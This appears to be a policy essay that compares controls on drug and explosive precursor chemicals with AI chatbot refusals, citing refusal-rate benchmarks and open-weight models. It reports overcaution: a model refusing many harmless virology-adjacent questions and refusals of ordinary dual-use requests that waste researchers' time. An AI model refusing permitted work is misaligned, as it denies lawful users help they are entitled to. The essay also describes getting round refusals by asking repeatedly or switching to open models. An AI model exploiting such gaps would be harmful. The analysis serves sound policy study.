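| Fentanyl shortage, 2023 | Possibly Chinese suppliers | Other suppliers, nitazenes | Traffickers | Purity fell by more than half | At least 18 months | Deaths halved by 2025, partly for other reasons | Not measured |
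| Northern Irish fertiliser licences, 1972 | Sellers and farmers | Supplies from Great Britain | Organised armed group | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Dearer fertiliser, licence forms |
| Afghan fertiliser ban, 2010 | Farmers, later two factories | Smuggled fertiliser, another chemical | Insurgents | Bomb events kept rising | None visible | Bombs no less effective | Farmers reported large crop losses |
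| EU explosives rules, 2014 and 2021 | Shops and websites | Other chemicals, other weapons | Lone actors and small cells | Fewer restricted products on sale | Continuing | Too few attacks to tell | Withdrawn products, licences |
| AI refusals | Chat models | Search engines, other models | Mostly lawful users | Some users leave, others try again | Until another model catches up | Not measured | Blocked research and lost time |

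The cost to lawful users is the hardest to estimate. *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience* (Finlay, Stoecker and Cunningham, 2015) estimated it for cold medicine by asking 2,000 online workers to choose between imaginary products with different prices and restrictions. People wanted $9.68 off a box to accept buying it from behind the counter and $14.17 off to accept needing a prescription, on top of any doctor's fee. But they would accept the unrestricted substitute, phenylephrine, for a discount of only $4.09. Buyers who mind the counter more than the substitute can switch, so the loss from counter sales should be nearer $4 than $10, unless the substitute doesn't work.

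Mississippi already had counter sales, so its prescription rule added about $4.49 to the burden of buying each packet. People bought roughly 749,000 packets there in 2009, so the added burden was about $3.4 million a year, somewhat less than the $4.5 million a year the state saved in clean-up, injuries and deaths. Washington has more than twice as many people, but police there reported only 33 laboratory incidents in 2011. Each incident cost $12,900, including foster care, so preventing all of them would have saved about $430,000, enough to justify the extra burden on only about 95,000 packets. A prescription rule could therefore be worthwhile in Mississippi and wasteful in Washington, even if it worked perfectly in both.

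### Five conditions for reducing harm

Five conditions might explain why some controls reduced harm and others moved it. Their effects can't be separated statistically, because there are only 11 cases and many share the same conditions, but each condition is tested by at least one case.

Controls seem to work better when a few suppliers dominate. The clearest falls in drug harm followed action against a few big suppliers, in the United States in 1995 and in Mexico in 2007. But two factories made most of the fertiliser that Afghan insurgents used, and the ban still failed because the insurgents needed only a small share of the output. The share of lawful trade that offenders need probably matters more, since large diversions are easier to notice.

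Supply can also be less concentrated than it looks. UNODC reports that methamphetamine producers in Afghanistan have relied heavily on ephedra, a plant that grows there, so they have little need for the few factories that make ephedrine. *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico*, from NSDPI, a research institute at the University of Virginia, found that some apparent shipping hubs exist only in company registrations, so inspectors posted there would find no cargo.

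The effects of a control should also last longer if the substitutes are poor. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that this is why controls on heroin and cocaine chemicals had more lasting effects than controls on methamphetamine chemicals, whose effects they say lasted between four months and two years. Their own results don't fit this very well. The 1989 rule affected cocaine for only one to two years and methamphetamine for up to three, and American methamphetamine use stayed low for seven years after the closure of the Mexican company.

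The quality of a substitute can also change. P2P methamphetamine was weak at first, but the supply had become purer and cheaper by 2011. According to UNODC, producers in some countries seem to have gone back to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine after 2022, once international controls covered some of the P2P chemicals. A regulator's judgment of how well a substitute works may be wrong within three years.

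Gatekeepers have more chances to stop or report someone who has to buy repeatedly. If each purchase has a 10 percent chance of leading to a refusal or a report, someone who buys 20 times has an 88 percent chance of at least one. However, a group of buyers, known as smurfs, can divide the purchases among themselves, and GAO found that laboratory incidents rose in the states that had tracked sales longest.

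Unskilled and poorly organised actors are easier to stop. Mississippi's small producers often gave up when they could no longer get tablets, whereas Mexican traffickers changed their whole method of production. But stopping an unskilled drug producer prevents little drug use if a skilled one can supply the same customers. A lone attacker has no customers for someone else to supply, so a successful refusal should prevent more of the harm. Such a person may need to buy only once, though, and registers and licences did not stop several attackers in Europe from getting regulated chemicals.

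Covering alternative sources looks like the most useful condition for reducing harm, and the hardest to achieve. The 1995 shortage came as India and the Czech Republic were tightening their exports, and Arkansas and Alabama helped Mississippi by asking Mississippi residents for prescriptions too. Controls also have to cover substitute chemicals, not just sellers. Mexico's 2008 ban covered nearly all lawful trade in pseudoephedrine but had little measured effect, because producers were already moving to other chemicals.

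It is also hard to tell whether coverage is complete. NSDPI's *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026) reports that Mexico's more recent reforms coincided with a visible decline in precursor shipments, but warns that the trade may shift elsewhere. Observed shipments would also decline if traffickers had already moved to unmonitored routes.

Final harm fell most clearly where a control reached a market's main suppliers before producers had a good substitute, which none of the retail rules did.

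### Chemicals run out, but answers can be kept

A bomber who uses up a bag of fertiliser has to buy another, but someone who gets an answer from a chatbot can keep it indefinitely and pass it on. If shops refuse 90 percent of a drug producer's purchases, the producer gets a tenth of the material. But if a model refuses a question 90 percent of the time at random, someone who asks ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting a full answer.

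The difference is smaller when the model provides a service. A beginner in a laboratory may need to know why one step failed, and then why the next one did. Each question requires access to the model, so the user is a repeat customer again, and the company can review their history or close the account. Refusal should therefore work better against people who need weeks of tailored advice than against people who need one fact. This advantage disappears if the user downloads a capable model, because they can then keep asking as long as they have a computer that can run it.

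### Chat refusals, release decisions and verified access

A chatbot's refusal is much like a pharmacist's. Neither can usually verify a person's purpose, and both turn away many harmless people for every dangerous one. The main difference is that a person can try another chatbot within seconds, without the drive that reaching another pharmacy may require.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested how often these alternatives refuse. They asked 52 models 398 biology questions that they thought models should refuse to answer for the general public, and 144 harmless ones, ten times each. Refusal rates on the risky questions ranged from 5.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The strictest open-weight model refused 47.1 percent.

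DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 risky questions, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Four leading closed models together still answered about 60 percent, even though one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, contributed nothing, so removing open-weight models would not have solved the problem. In the earlier accounting model, one company's refusal rate r can be 0.95 while s, the share of refused users who succeed elsewhere, stays close to 1.

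But the test counted any answer that contained the substance of what the user asked for, whether or not it was accurate or complete, so it measured access rather than usefulness. DeepSeek-V3.1 is also an older model, so a user who turned to it after being refused might get worse help.

Refusal rates can also change quickly. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, and GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2 to 52.3 percent. Gemini still answered nearly all the harmless questions, which suggests that better-aimed safeguards don't have to burden lawful users. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused risky questions most often, answered only 76.3 percent of the harmless ones, while most models answered more than 98 percent. The harmless questions it refused were mostly on topics close to the dangerous ones, so people in fields such as virology would notice these refusals most.

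For AI, the closest equivalent of a wholesale control is a developer's decision about what to include in the training data and whether to release the model's parameters. *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an expert update, cites evidence that filtering harmful topics out of the training data can make open-weight models harder to misuse, but describes the protections for such models as immature. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the decision to release determines whether anyone can enforce later safeguards.

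The history of chemical controls offers only limited encouragement for controlling access to an AI model's parameters. Closing a chemical supplier worked because drug producers soon ran out of material, but closing an AI developer would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. The DEA could also wait for evidence that a particular company was supplying traffickers, whereas a control on parameters has to come before release, when nobody knows how people will misuse them.

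Some kinds of information can be controlled more tightly than chemicals, which licence holders take home. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) describes secure research environments in which approved scientists bring their code to the data and leave with only the results that pass a check. They can train a model on hazardous data without taking a copy of it.

Verified access is the closest match to a licence. Marshall and colleagues would close 249 of their questions to all general users but open the other 149 to verified researchers. For computer security, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes blocking dual-use requests from most users while letting authenticated researchers make them under closer monitoring. An AI company can see how a verified user works with the model from day to day, which is more than a shop learns about a licensed buyer, but it cannot see where the answers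 go afterwards. False identities defeated sales tracking in Tennessee and could defeat a careless verification programme. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* finds no binding system for verifying customers, either for AI models or for companies that make DNA to order.

### When an open model catches up

The argument that refusal achieves little is strongest in computer security. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten models on requests of varying risk. Five of the seven closed models refused every request to demonstrate or exploit a software flaw, including 157 lower-risk requests for demonstrations. The three open-weight models refused five, ten and none.

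Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, the model that refused none, also turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per version. So an attacker refused by a closed model can use an open one that is good enough and rarely refuses. Refusals then mainly inconvenience people who want to test their own software. Many cyberattacks also need no special materials, so no shop could still stop the attacker by refusing a sale.

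The argument for refusal is that open models still lag behind closed ones, and that even small obstacles stop some people. Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, and separately estimates a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity. That gives software companies some time to fix flaws if they learn of them early.

Using an open model can also be difficult. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that running and adapting the largest ones takes so much expertise that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. However, commercial services host open models, so users don't have to run them themselves. *CyberDualEval* accessed all three of its open models that way. Hosts could screen customers too, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes cloud providers' customer checks as inconsistent.

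There is better evidence that small obstacles matter. German motorcycle thefts fell when thieves needed a helmet, and refusals made several groups of chatbot users more likely to stop writing. A teenager acting on impulse may never look for a second model, so refusing them may prevent harm even when a comparable open model exists, though nobody has measured how often. An organised group almost certainly will look for one, so refusing it in that case achieves very little beyond possibly giving investigators a lead.

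Refusal also matters less where another gatekeeper can stop the same attempt. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that practical barriers still make it hard to produce effective biological or chemical weapons, and recommends verified access to AI along with screening by companies that supply materials. Suppose order screening stops 60 percent of attempts and a chat refusal independently stops 10 percent (both figures are invented). Together they stop 64 percent, so the refusal adds only four percentage points. If screening stops 20 percent, the refusal adds eight points, but raising screening to 60 percent would add another 36. For biological weapons, better checks on DNA orders may therefore prevent more harm than further training chatbots to refuse.

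### What AI companies should refuse

If every company drops a refusal as soon as an open model gives the same answer, the result can be bad even though the decision may be correct for any one company. In the same way, each shop could justify selling to a suspicious customer because the shop next door would. This is why Marshall and colleagues want a minimum standard across the industry. Such a standard could not recall models that are already public, but it could still cover questions that only the newest models answer well.

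The standard for refusal should be narrow. Companies have good reason to refuse requests that could contribute to mass casualties, even when the benefit of each refusal is uncertain, because lawful users rarely need that information and those who do can get it through verified access. Companies should also keep records of serious attempts, since they can't detect dangerous users by refusal alone. Refusing more ordinary dual-use questions is pointless when open models will answer them, and it still wastes students' and researchers' time.

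Developers could test each blocked topic against the best open model every few months and remove the blocks that no longer make a difference. They should decide separately whether to release a new model's parameters, because they can restore a chat refusal within days but cannot take back a release. Cold-medicine rules had no regular review of whether they still made a difference. Oregon kept its prescription requirement for more than 15 years, although most of its methamphetamine laboratories had disappeared before the rule began.
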